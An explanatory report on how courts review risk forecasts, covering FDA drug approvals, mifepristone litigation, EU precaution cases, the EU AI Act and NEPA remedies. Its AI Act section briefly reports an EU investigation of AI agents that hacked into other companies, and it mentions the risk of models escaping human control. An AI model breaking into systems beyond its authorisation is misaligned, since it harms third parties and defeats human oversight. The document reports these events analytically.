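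Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes that the appeals court did not decide whether fluoride at 0.7 mg/L is an unreasonable risk. The court sent the case back for a new decision based only on the record of the first trial. Justice Kagan gave the petitioners until October 18, 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). If the Ninth Circuit's order stands, the trial court will have to judge the risk on the evidence from 2020, without the toxicology program's finished review or the pooled figure of 0.28 mg/L.

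## Drug approvals, where the maker must prove safety first

The fluoride petitioners had to persuade a judge that a chemical already in drinking water was dangerous. The maker of a new drug must instead prove that it is safe, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is too weak.

When the FDA approves a drug, it predicts how the drug will affect millions of people from the maker's tests on perhaps a few thousand. Rare side effects are the main difficulty. If a side effect affects a share p of patients, the chance that it affects none of the n patients in a trial is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people without a single case of liver failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, as many as 1,000 could still suffer liver failure. Trial doctors also tend to watch their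 patients more closely than ordinary clinics do.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act tells the FDA when to refuse an application. Judge Elrod (2023), in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*, lists the main grounds:

- The maker has not supplied tests showing that the drug is safe under the conditions on its proposed label.
- Other information before the FDA tends to show that the drug is unsafe.
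- There is no "substantial evidence", from well-controlled trials, that the drug will do what the maker claims.

The FDA judges a drug's safety by weighing its risks against its benefits, so it may accept heart damage in a few patients from a cancer drug but not from a headache pill. The balance also depends on who takes the drug and how. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require extra conditions, such as limits on who may prescribe a drug, if it finds them necessary for the benefits to outweigh the risks. These conditions are called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). The FDA can correct its first forecast after approval, because makers must report the harms they learn about and the agency can order more studies or withdraw the drug.

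### Refusals, and whether the FDA changed the test

Since the maker has the burden of proof, the FDA can justify a refusal by pointing to a gap in the evidence. A court then asks only whether the FDA was reasonable in concluding that the gap exists, and the maker can usually fill it with another study.

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a Supreme Court case about flavored e-cigarettes, shows how hard it is to overturn a refusal. The FDA regulates e-cigarettes as tobacco products under a 2009 law that also puts the burden on the maker, who must show that a new product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". For e-cigarettes, the FDA compares the benefit to adults who give up smoking with the harm to young people who start using nicotine.

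Before the companies applied, the FDA told them it did not expect them to need long-term studies and that it might accept other sound evidence. It then refused huge numbers of applications for flavored products. It said the applicants had no randomized trial, no study that followed users over time, and no similarly reliable evidence that their flavors helped smokers quit more than tobacco-flavored products did. Two companies complained that the FDA had changed the test after they applied.

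Under the change-of-position doctrine, an agency may change its policy, but it must acknowledge the change, give good reasons, and consider people who seriously relied on the old policy. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. Justice Alito found the refusals "sufficiently consistent" with the earlier guidance, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The law firm Wiggin and Dana explains that the Fifth Circuit had been too eager to treat guidance full of caveats as a definite position. Justice Sotomayor added that the FDA had been flexible about the form of the evidence but had never suggested it would relax the legal standard, as Howe (2025) reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling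 against FDA in flavored vape dispute*.

The companies also offered evidence against the FDA's view that flavors have a powerful effect. The Court found it too weak and noted that it was outside the administrative record, according to the extract in Tobacco Control Laws' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC, d/b/a Triton Distribution*.

The FDA's one mistake was to tell applicants that their plans for keeping products away from young people were important and then not read those plans. At the Supreme Court, it no longer disputed the error but argued that it would have refused the applications anyway. The justices told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether the error mattered, using the correct standard.

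The ruling is a sensible reading of hedged guidance, but it gives agencies a reason to keep hedging. An agency that specifies the studies it wants may have to explain itself if it later asks for more, which an agency with vague guidance can usually avoid. Applicants then have to guess which expensive study will be enough.

### Why outsiders seldom overturn an approval

A company can sue when the FDA refuses its product, because the refusal clearly injures it. People who think the FDA approved a drug too easily have a much harder time suing. The doctors who challenged mifepristone lost at the Supreme Court in 2024 because they lacked standing. Outsiders usually also have to petition the FDA first, and they have six years to sue after the agency decides.

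The mifepristone dispute shows how these rules work together. The FDA approved the drug in 2000, and opponents petitioned against the approval in 2002. The FDA did not reject the petition until 2016, and the opponents then missed the six-year deadline to sue over the rejection. They argued that the FDA had reopened the question by relaxing its conditions for using the drug. Judge Elrod, writing for the Fifth Circuit, replied that the FDA had taken the original approval as given and considered only the new conditions. The challenge to a generic version, approved in 2019, failed because there was no evidence that any patient of the doctors who sued had taken it.

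Outsiders who get past these barriers still have to show that the FDA was unreasonable, mostly using evidence that the maker produced. Patients whom a refused drug would have helped rarely go to court either, so only the company is likely to challenge an overcautious decision.

### Six changes at once

The opponents did better against the relaxed conditions. The original approval relied on three trials, one American and two French. In the American trial 7.9% of the women needed surgery afterward, and in the French trials 4.5% did, for reasons that included heavy bleeding and continuing pregnancy. The trials had strict safeguards, such as an ultrasound scan and four hours of monitoring after the second drug, misoprostol. The FDA did not require all of these in ordinary use, but it set conditions of its own, and in 2016 it changed six of them:

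| Condition | 2000 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest stage of pregnancy | 49 days | 70 days |
| Who may prescribe | Doctors | Also others, such as nurse practitioners |
| Visits in person | Three | One |
| Harms prescribers must report | Deaths and other serious events | Deaths only |
| Dose of mifepristone | 600 mg | 200 mg |
| Misoprostol | 400 micrograms, swallowed | 800 micrograms, held in the cheek |

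In August 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that the FDA had probably acted arbitrarily. The agency had studied the changes individually, and sometimes several at once, but never all of them together. The FDA argued that the law does not require a study that exactly matches the way people will use a drug. Elrod agreed, but said that the FDA had not addressed the combined effect. It should have acknowledged the question, decided whether its evidence was enough to answer it, and explained why.

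When safeguards back each other up, studying the removal of each one separately can understate the harm of removing them all. Suppose 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition, and two independent checks each catch it 90% of the time. Together, the checks miss 10 patients. Removing either one raises that to 100, an increase of 90. Adding both increases to the original 10 gives an estimate of 190 missed patients with neither check in place, but all 1,000 would be missed.

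The real changes were not this simple, and some could have offset others. For example, a lower dose of mifepristone might reduce side effects. The FDA could also have argued that its trials overlapped enough to cover the important combinations. Nobody can test all 64 combinations of six changes, but the FDA was approving only one new combination and had itself called the changes "interrelated". It was reasonable to ask it to explain how they would work together.

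### What five reports can show

The court also objected to the FDA's decision to stop requiring prescribers to report nonfatal harms. The FDA reasoned that the drug's safety record was "essentially unchanged" after 15 years of reports, but that record came from use under the old conditions, which the FDA was relaxing at the same time.

In 2021 the FDA decided to drop the last required in-person visit, so that women could get the drug by mail. It relied partly on its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), a database to which doctors report voluntarily. FAERS contained five reports from a period when a court had blocked the in-person requirement, and the FDA saw no difference from when the requirement was in force. The Fifth Circuit objected that an agency cannot end a reporting duty and then "use the resulting absence of data to support its decision."

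The number of reports equals the number of harms multiplied by the share reported. Suppose doctors report 60% of complications when they have to and 10% when they don't. If complications double from 100 to 200 when the duty to report ends, reports fall from 60 to 20. Anyone who looked only at the reports would conclude that the drug had become safer.

The FDA's best answer is that it compared two periods with the same reporting rules. If doctors reported the same share of complications in both, underreporting would not hide a change. Also, three of the five reports involved deaths, which prescribers still had to report. But five reports are too few for a useful comparison. A count of five is consistent with a true average anywhere from about two to 12, so the FDA could easily have missed a doubling.

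Some of the court's evidence was weaker than its reasoning. One doctor testified that Planned Parenthood alone had recorded 1,530 adverse events in 2010, while FAERS had 664 from all providers. Prescribers still had to report serious events in 2010, so the later end of that duty cannot explain the gap. Either many prescribers ignored the duty or the two counts included different kinds of event. If prescribers ignored it, restoring the duty would not produce complete data, and the 15 years of reports that reassured the FDA were also incomplete.

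The mifepristone manufacturer Danco still had to report serious harms it knew about, and the FDA argued that this was enough. Elrod replied that Danco has no direct contact with patients, and its data turned out to contain the same cases as FAERS.

The FDA had also reviewed published studies of remote prescribing. It called them "not inconsistent" with its conclusion but "not adequate on their own" to show that mailing the drug was safe. Many were small or lacked follow-up, and serious complications are so rare that only large studies could detect a change in their rate. The judges treated these admissions as almost enough to rule against the agency. That seems harsh, since several weak sources that agree can together provide stronger evidence than any one of them.

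The two sides disagreed partly about who must prove what. A maker must prove that its drug is safe, which suggests keeping a safeguard when there is doubt. But the FDA may impose extra conditions only if it finds them necessary, which suggests removing a safeguard when nobody can show that it helps. Researchers can test whether a condition helps. In a randomized trial of the form that mifepristone patients must sign, patients who read and signed it before taking a knowledge test knew no more about medication abortion than those who took the test first, according to RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection in FDA's REMS*.

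### Louisiana's suit

The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in 2024 on standing, without deciding whether the FDA's reasoning was adequate. States then continued the challenge. Louisiana, which bans most abortions, sued in October 2025 over the FDA's 2023 decision to make mail delivery permanent. Louisiana said the policy led to nearly 1,000 illegal abortions a month in the state, and that the state had paid $92,000 for emergency care for two women.

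By then the FDA had new leadership and was reviewing the drug's safety again. It admitted a "lack of adequate consideration" in its earlier approvals of the conditions and did not defend them. The trial judge thought Louisiana would probably win but left the policy in force while the FDA finished its review. On May 1, 2026, the Fifth Circuit suspended the policy. Judge Duncan (2026), in *State of Louisiana v. Food & Drug Administration*, repeated the court's criticisms of the missing reports and the published studies. He omitted the point about combined changes because Louisiana challenged only the 2023 decision.

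Duncan also relied on the FDA's admission, but this argument is weaker. The admission came in September 2025, more than two years after the decision, and courts normally judge a decision on the record and the reasons given at the time. An agency can choose not to defend its decision, but a change of leadership does not alter what the earlier studies found. The manufacturers did defend the decision, and GenBioPro (2026), which makes the generic version, argued to the Supreme Court that the FDA was right to find the in-person requirement unnecessary for safety.

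In *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026), the Supreme Court blocked the Fifth Circuit's order on May 14 while the appeal continues, without giving reasons. Justices Thomas and Alito dissented, mainly because they thought the manufacturers had not shown the kind of harm that justifies emergency relief. The Trump administration filed no brief at that stage, according to KFF's *Supreme Court Leaves Mifepristone Access Unchanged*.

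Former FDA commissioners and a group of drug and biotech companies have since filed briefs opposing Louisiana, according to the ACLU's *State of Louisiana v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* reports that a Fifth Circuit panel asked Louisiana's lawyer tough questions about standing at the September hearing. The panel had apparently not ruled by early December. Several other state lawsuits over the drug are under way.

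The FDA expected to finish its safety study of the abortion pill in mid-December and to report by March 2027, according to ABC News' *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue into next year* (2026). The study searches records from large health networks and insurers for unknown side effects. This improves on FAERS because an insurer's records can include a hospital visit that no doctor reported. But the records could miss women who paid for the drug themselves, and a broad search produces false alarms. If the FDA checked 1,000 possible side effects at the usual 5% threshold without correcting for the number of checks, it would expect about 50 false positives even if the drug were harmless. Health experts worry that the review could skip over established science (Mogensen, *FDA just launched a study on the abortion pill*, 2026).

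If the FDA restores the in-person requirement, the change-of-position doctrine will apply to that decision too. The agency would have to explain why it no longer accepts its repeated findings that the drug is safe without an in-person visit.

### How much of the reasoning is law

The Supreme Court reversed the 2023 opinion, so it no longer binds any court and its point about combined changes has little direct authority. A challenger can still make the argument under the seatbelt case, since the joint effect of several changes can be an important aspect of the problem. The argument will be strongest when the changes remove safeguards against the same danger, and weakest when the challenger merely names an untested combination.

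The argument about missing reports has more support. Fifth Circuit panels accepted it in April 2023, August 2023 and May 2026, but only in preliminary rulings. The Supreme Court blocked or reversed the result each time without addressing the argument. Similar reasoning helped decide the D.C. Circuit's 2012 nuclear-waste case and its gas-train case, where the reassuring record came from different conditions. In the mifepristone case, the agency had also reduced its own ability to detect harm, which is a stronger reason for doubt.

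Under either argument, the FDA could collect better data, explain how the remaining safeguards work together, and continue to allow mail delivery.

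## How European courts review forecasts, and the EU AI Act

The Fifth Circuit faulted the FDA for never considering its six changes together. Judges in the European Union look for the same kind of omission. The EU's General Court hears challenges to decisions by EU institutions such as the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Court of Justice hears appeals, but only on points of law. If a challenger wins, the court annuls the measure, and the institution must then address the gap left by the annulment.

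On complex scientific questions, European judges look for a "manifest error of assessment". They may not replace the authority's scientific judgment with their own, but they can annul a decision if the evidence could not plausibly support it. The authority must also show that it considered all the relevant facts, as American agencies must, and challengers can often make a stronger case on this point.

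### An antibiotic in animal feed

In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that related drugs would stop working in hospitals. Scientists had not established that this was happening. An EU scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the drug.

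Pfizer, the producer, sued and lost on every point in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), according to the UN Environment Programme's summary. The court relied on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a potentially serious danger before scientists have settled whether it is real, so the Council did not have to wait for patients to fall ill.

The judges also held that a risk assessment need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence" of the danger, but that a ban cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case). The Council had a plausible mechanism and some studies of resistance, although experts disagreed about what the studies proved. The Council could depart from its committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

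This leaves a wide range of evidence between proof and conjecture. A laboratory result with a known mechanism probably falls within that range, even if no accident has happened. A danger supported only by theoretical argument is harder to classify, because the court wanted some scientific support but did not say how much.

### No reasonable scientific doubt

The EU's Habitats Directive requires the caution that *Pfizer* only permits. Before authorities approve a project that is likely to significantly affect a protected natural site, they must assess the effects using the best scientific knowledge. The leading case, *Waddenzee* (2004), concerned mechanical cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea. The Court of Justice held that authorities may approve such a project only if they are certain that it will not harm the integrity of the site. According to the summary in InforMEA, an environmental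 law database, this means that "no reasonable scientific doubt remains". *In dubio pro natura* (Van Eeckhoutte, 2024) interprets the case as giving the site priority over the project whenever scientific uncertainty remains. The directive makes an exception for projects of overriding public interest that have no alternative.

Suppose respected ecologists estimate a 10% chance that dredging will ruin the shellfish beds that a site's birds feed on. Under NEPA, an American agency could describe that risk and license the dredging anyway. Under *Pfizer*, an authority could refuse, and a court would probably uphold the refusal. Under *Waddenzee*, the authority has to refuse unless the exception applies.

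The standard also changes what a challenger has to prove. In a habitats case, a credible rival estimate may be enough to win because it creates doubt, whereas even a better estimate is not enough under *Seven County*. The habitats standard is workable for a mudflat with known boundaries and species, but applying it to a whole new technology would come close to a ban.

### The density of a white pigment

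Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paint, toys and medicines. In 2016 a French agency proposed classifying it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) preferred a weaker label, "suspected" carcinogen, and the Commission applied that label to certain fine powders. Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued.

The committee's opinion, which ECHA adopted in 2017, relied heavily on an experiment in which female rats breathed very fine titanium dioxide for two years. Of 100 exposed rats, 13 developed a malignant lung tumor called adenocarcinoma, compared with one of 217 unexposed rats. But when a rat's lungs are so full of dust that they can no longer clear it, the tumors may reveal little about people. The committee therefore checked how full the lungs were:

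1. Cells called macrophages clear dust by swallowing it. By one estimate, a rat's lungs contain 25 cubic millimeters of these cells, and clearance almost stops once dust fills 60% of that volume, or 15 cubic millimeters.
2. After two years, the rats had about 40 milligrams of titanium dioxide in their lungs.
3. The committee converted this weight into a volume using the density of solid titanium dioxide, 4.3 milligrams per cubic millimeter. The dust then filled about 9.3 cubic millimeters, or 37% of the cells, which the committee rounded to 40%.
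4. Because 40% is below 60%, the committee accepted the study. It had refused to rely on another rat study, in which the dust exceeded the limit.

The mistake was in the third step. Very fine particles stick together in clumps with gaps between them, so a clump takes up more room than the same weight of solid material. The result depends on how loose the clumps are:

| Assumed density (mg per mm³) | Volume of 40 mg (mm³) | Share of macrophage volume filled |
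|---|---|---|
| 4.3 (solid) | 9.3 | 37% |
| 3.5 | 11.4 | 46% |
| 2.7 | 14.8 | 59% |
| 2.0 | 20.0 | 80% |

The study fails the committee's own test if the clumps have a density below about 2.7, which happens when gaps make up more than about 38% of their volume. A share that high is quite plausible, since marbles poured into a jar leave roughly 40% of it empty. The committee had recorded that the individual particles measured 15 to 40 nanometers but behaved in the air like particles of about 800 nanometers, a sign that they had clumped.

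The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. It found the committee's conclusion about the lungs implausible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *CWS Powder Coatings and Others v Commission* (2022). It also held that the law covers only substances with an "intrinsic" property of causing cancer, and that the danger here came from the amount and form of the dust.

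France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Ćapeta, who gave the Court of Justice an independent opinion before it ruled, sided with them. In her view, the committee had known about the clumping, and its poor explanation did not prove that it had ignored the problem. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025), a law firm's article that welcomes the outcome for industry, quotes her as writing that "The courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists." She would have let judges annul the Commission's choice if it was "scientifically impossible", which is very hard to prove.

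In *France v CWS Powder Coatings and Others* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with her that the General Court had gone too far, because choosing the right density required a scientific assessment, which was not the judges' job. But it upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account. Nothing in the committee's opinion showed that it had considered how clumping affected the calculation, and scientific uncertainty about the density did not excuse this omission. The Court left open what counts as an intrinsic property.

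foodwatch's *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* calls the ruling contradictory, and the campaign group fears that it will encourage more challenges from industry. Weimer and Morvillo, in *Out of balance*, had already argued that the General Court overstepped in 2022. Bailleux criticizes the Court of Justice from the other direction, for relying on conceptual distinctions because it was reluctant to review the science openly. A judge who faults a committee for omitting a factor has already decided that the factor matters, and that is partly a scientific judgment.

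Bailleux is right about that, but the distinction still matters in practice. Under the Court of Justice's reasoning, the committee could consider the clumping, explain why the solid density was still the best choice, and adopt the same label again. The General Court's reasoning would have made that very difficult. The American judges who rejected the EPA's gas model for a solid chemical left the agency a similar chance to explain its choice and keep it.

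The committee might have had trouble using it, though. Lung clearance can also be measured directly, without any assumption about density. In the study the committee accepted, the lungs took 368 days to clear half the dust, compared with 61 to 93 days in unexposed rats. Other experiments, at the highest dose used in the study it rejected, gave 330 and 838 days. These measurements don't clearly separate the accepted study from the rejected one. The annulment removed the duty to label the powders but did not establish that they are safe to breathe.

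### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes AI developers forecast harm themselves. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
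- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model adequately against theft and tampering.

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

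A voluntary code of practice details how developers can comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework that defines in advance how much risk it will accept, with a safety margin. It then assesses each model against that framework and sends the AI Office a report. Developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

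A developer must assess and reduce the risks, but it need not remove all reasonable scientific doubt. This standard is stricter than NEPA's for agencies but much less strict than the *Waddenzee* standard for cockle fishing. The framework may matter most in a dispute, because judges could hold a developer to its own limits, as they held the EPA to its guidelines in the glyphosate case, though that possibility also gives the developer a reason to write the limits loosely.

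Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A spokesman said in September that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

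The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 providers and covered safety and copyright (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). In October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked into other companies, which Euronews describes as the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One difficulty is that its duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so they may not cover a break-in during a company's internal tests. By early December the AI Office had apparently not issued a fine or a binding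 order under these rules, and no case about them seems to have reached the EU courts.

The incidents would help the Commission defend an order in court, because once an agent has broken into a real company, the risk of further break-ins is no longer "purely hypothetical". They would give weaker support to an order based on a much larger danger, such as a model that escapes human control altogether. To defend that order, the Commission would need evidence connecting the break-ins to the larger danger.

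### Who can challenge the Commission

A developer that receives a binding order or a fine can ask the General Court to annul it, normally within two months and ten days. The measure must have legal effects, much as an American agency's action must be final, so a letter that only asks for information may not qualify. Suing does not suspend the order, so a developer facing a recall would have to ask the court separately to suspend it temporarily.

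The court would probably review the Commission's view of the risk for manifest error. Suppose the AI Office recalls a model because it helped novices plan cyberattacks in tests, and the developer objects that the office had switched off the filters that protect the public version. After the titanium dioxide case, the judges should ask whether the office considered the filters and explained why they did not change its conclusion, but should not decide how well the filters work. The court has more freedom with fines, since the Act lets it cancel, reduce or increase them.

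EU courts will rarely hear a challenge from people who think the Commission has been too lenient. Someone who challenges a decision addressed to another party must generally show that it concerns them "directly and individually". Since *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), "individually" has meant that the decision affects the challenger because of some quality or circumstance that sets them apart from everyone else. In 2021 the Court of Justice refused to hear a case brought by families from several countries who wanted stricter EU climate targets, even though climate change might affect each of them differently.

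This test is much harder to meet than the American rules on standing. NRDC could sue over methyl bromide partly because the danger reached all its members. In the EU courts, a danger that everyone shares counts against the challenger, and most of the systemic risks in the AI Act are shared in this way. As a result, judges will mostly hear arguments that the Commission was too strict.

Outsiders sometimes reach the Court of Justice through a national court instead. In *Waddenzee*, environmental groups challenged the fishing licenses in the Netherlands, and the Dutch court asked the Court of Justice how to read the directive. This route requires a national decision to challenge. There usually won't be one for general-purpose models, because the Commission makes those decisions, although national authorities enforce the Act for many other AI systems. Members of the public can report some suspected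 violations to the AI Office through an online complaint tool, and developers' staff have a separate confidential channel. Filing a complaint does not in itself give anyone the right to sue if the office doesn't act.

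## What a court orders, and whether review improves forecasts

An American court that finds a risk assessment inadequate normally sends the decision back to the agency rather than rewriting the assessment itself. The court must also decide what happens in the meantime. Vacatur cancels the decision, so a license or rule is no longer in effect. Remand without vacatur leaves the decision in force while the agency corrects its work. An injunction goes further and orders someone to stop an activity.

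### Canceling the decision or leaving it in force

Courts usually choose between the first two by applying the test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1993 D.C. Circuit case. They weigh how serious the flaw is, including how likely the agency is to reach the same result with better reasons, against the disruption that canceling the decision would cause.

Canceling a decision tends to become more disruptive as a lawsuit runs, because the developer can keep building. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) cites a 2018 study that put the median length of a NEPA suit at 23 months. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* (Danko, Hernandez and Wagner) describes three appeals that year about the remedy, and in all three the judges left the decision in force. In one, the D.C. Circuit found errors in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) environmental work but did not want to disrupt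 projects that were otherwise well studied. In another, a judge pointed out that canceling the decision at once would have left the winning challengers with less protection than if they had never sued.

In *Seven County*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a flawed EIS does not necessarily require a judge to cancel the project, at least without some reason to think a fuller study might have led the agency to refuse it. Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* offers two readings of this passage. The Court may have meant that such a flaw is harmless and the agency need not fix anything, or it may have endorsed remand without vacatur, which requires the agency to redo the study while the project goes ahead.

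The second reading is better for forecasts, since under the first an agency could ignore a danger and never have to examine it. Under either reading, asking whether the agency might have refused the project is too narrow, because agencies seldom refuse large projects, but a better study can lead them to add safeguards, such as wider spacing between casks of nuclear fuel.

Opponents of the Utah railway asked for the cancellation of its approval to stand, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) refused in October and returned the case to the Surface Transportation Board with the approval in force.

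Judges still canceled some decisions after *Seven County*. In December 2025, a federal court in Montana threw out the approval of a 16,500-acre logging project near Yellowstone National Park, according to the National Law Review's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* (2026). The Forest Service had estimated how many miles of temporary road the loggers would need but had not said where the roads would go. Grizzly bears need land far from any road, so the harm depends on the roads' location as well as their mileage. The judge thought this gap was too basic to fix while leaving the approval in force. The project had also violated two wildlife and forestry laws that, unlike NEPA, limit what the agency may approve.

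The permitting law of December 3, 2026 allows courts only to send a flawed NEPA study back to the agency, so the choice between the two remedies will matter mostly under other statutes, such as those on chemicals and drugs.

### Stopping the activity

A challenger who wants an injunction has to prove more than a bad forecast. The leading case concerned Navy training off southern California with a type of sonar that can injure whales and dolphins. The Navy had written only a short environmental assessment for 14 exercises. Its computer models predicted eight potential injuries to common dolphins a year, which the Navy thought it could avoid, and 274 temporary disturbances of beaked whales. The Navy said it had trained there for 40 years without one documented injury. The environmental groups replied that beaked whales dive so deep that people might not notice an injury.

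The trial judge let the exercises continue but ordered the Navy to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, rather than the Navy's existing limit of 200 yards. This made the area of the shutdown zone 121 times as large. The Ninth Circuit agreed, holding that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough when the challengers had a strong case.

The Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) rejected that standard. Anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, and the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even a likely injury to the animals. The justices also noted that the groups' underlying complaint was about a missing EIS, which a court could order the Navy to write without restricting the sonar.

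A plaintiff who fears a rare catastrophe may have difficulty showing that harm is "likely." A one-in-1,000 chance of disaster may be enough for a neighbor to sue and for an agency to have to study the danger, but a disaster with those odds is not likely in the ordinary sense. The neighbor could therefore win the case without stopping the activity. A judge might avoid this result by treating exposure to the risk as the injury, as the D.C. Circuit did when it let people living near reactors sue, but *Winter* does not clearly support that approach.

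The second leading case was about alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup. The Department of Agriculture lifted its restrictions on the crop in 2005 without an EIS. Over the next two years or so, more than 3,000 farmers planted an estimated 220,000 acres. Growers of ordinary alfalfa feared the new gene would spread into their fields, and a trial judge agreed that the department should have studied that risk. He canceled its decision, barred the department from allowing even limited planting until it finished an EIS, and banned almost all new planting nationwide.

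In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court lifted an injunction by seven votes to one, even though the government no longer disputed that it had violated NEPA. To get an injunction, a challenger must show an irreparable injury that money cannot remedy, a balance of hardships in their favor, and no harm to the public interest. A NEPA violation does not create a presumption that the challenger has met this test. The Agriculture Department might have allowed planting only at a safe distance from other alfalfa, with almost no risk to the growers, who could have sued again if it allowed too much planting. And if canceling the department's decision was enough to protect the growers, the judge had no reason to add an injunction.

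The last step works only if the court can cancel the decision. The 2026 law removes that remedy, on which *Monsanto* relied. A judge who may only return a NEPA study for correction has no milder way than an injunction to halt the activity.

### Two years without a new reactor license

Losing a case can lead an agency to suspend decisions even when the court has not ordered it to. In its 2012 ruling on nuclear waste, the D.C. Circuit canceled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general finding about stored fuel but did not tell the Commission to stop licensing reactors. Opponents of many plants then filed nearly identical petitions asking the Commission to stop. In August, the five commissioners agreed unanimously to issue no final licenses until they had dealt with the ruling, though staff continued to review applications (NRC, *CLI-12-16 Memorandum and Order*, 2012).

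The suspension lasted two years and affected 24 applications, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC approves final rule on used fuel storage*. Twelve were for combined licenses to build and run new reactors, and eight were to renew existing reactor licenses. The other four were for one operating license, two fuel-storage renewals and one early site permit.

The delay was smaller than those figures suggest. When the suspension began, Power Magazine reported that no license decisions were imminent, and when it ended, only two of the 24 applications were waiting for a final decision. Owners who apply for renewal in time can also keep a reactor running past its license's expiry date while the Commission decides. But staff and companies may have worked more slowly because they knew the Commission could not issue a license during the suspension, and a count of finished applications would not show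 that.

After the ruling, the Commission replaced a short assessment with a full EIS and studied leaks far more thoroughly. It also put disputes about fuel storage on hold in 21 licensing cases until the new rule settled them all in the same way, and then resumed issuing licenses. The ruling considerably improved the analysis, which is about as much as a statute like NEPA can be expected to do.

### How often agencies win

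Agencies win most NEPA cases. Danko and colleagues counted 32 federal appeals decisions in 2025, compared with an average of 23 a year from 2006 to 2024. In the 31 decisions they scored, agencies won 22 outright (71%), partly won six and lost three. At the Supreme Court, agencies have won all 18 NEPA cases.

Results differed widely between the agencies that had the most cases:

| Agency | Cases | Outright wins | Share |
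|---|---|---|---|
| FERC | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Department of War (formerly Defense) | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Department of Agriculture | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Department of the Interior | 5 | 2 | 40% |

These figures are rough. The wins that Danko and colleagues list for individual agencies add up to 24, not 22. They say the Department of Transportation won all three of its cases, but they also describe its loss in the case about gas trains. FERC's eight wins apparently include a case in which the D.C. Circuit sent its study back to correct errors but did not stop the projects. An agency's success rate therefore depends partly on whether a researcher scores the quality of the study or what happened to the project.

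The differences may also have little to do with how well each agency forecasts. FERC's cases all came from the D.C. Circuit, while many of the land agencies' cases came from the Ninth. People also sue some agencies far more than others. Dobkin cites one estimate that lawsuits follow 30.8% of the Forest Service's impact statements but only 1.9% of the Department of Energy's.

Two agencies whose work is equally good can have very different win rates in court. Suppose each writes 100 studies, of which ten are bad. Challengers sue the first agency only over its ten bad studies and win eight times, so the agency wins 20% of its cases. The second agency builds unpopular projects, so people sue it over 50 studies, including all ten bad ones. Challengers again win eight times, so this agency wins 84% of its cases.

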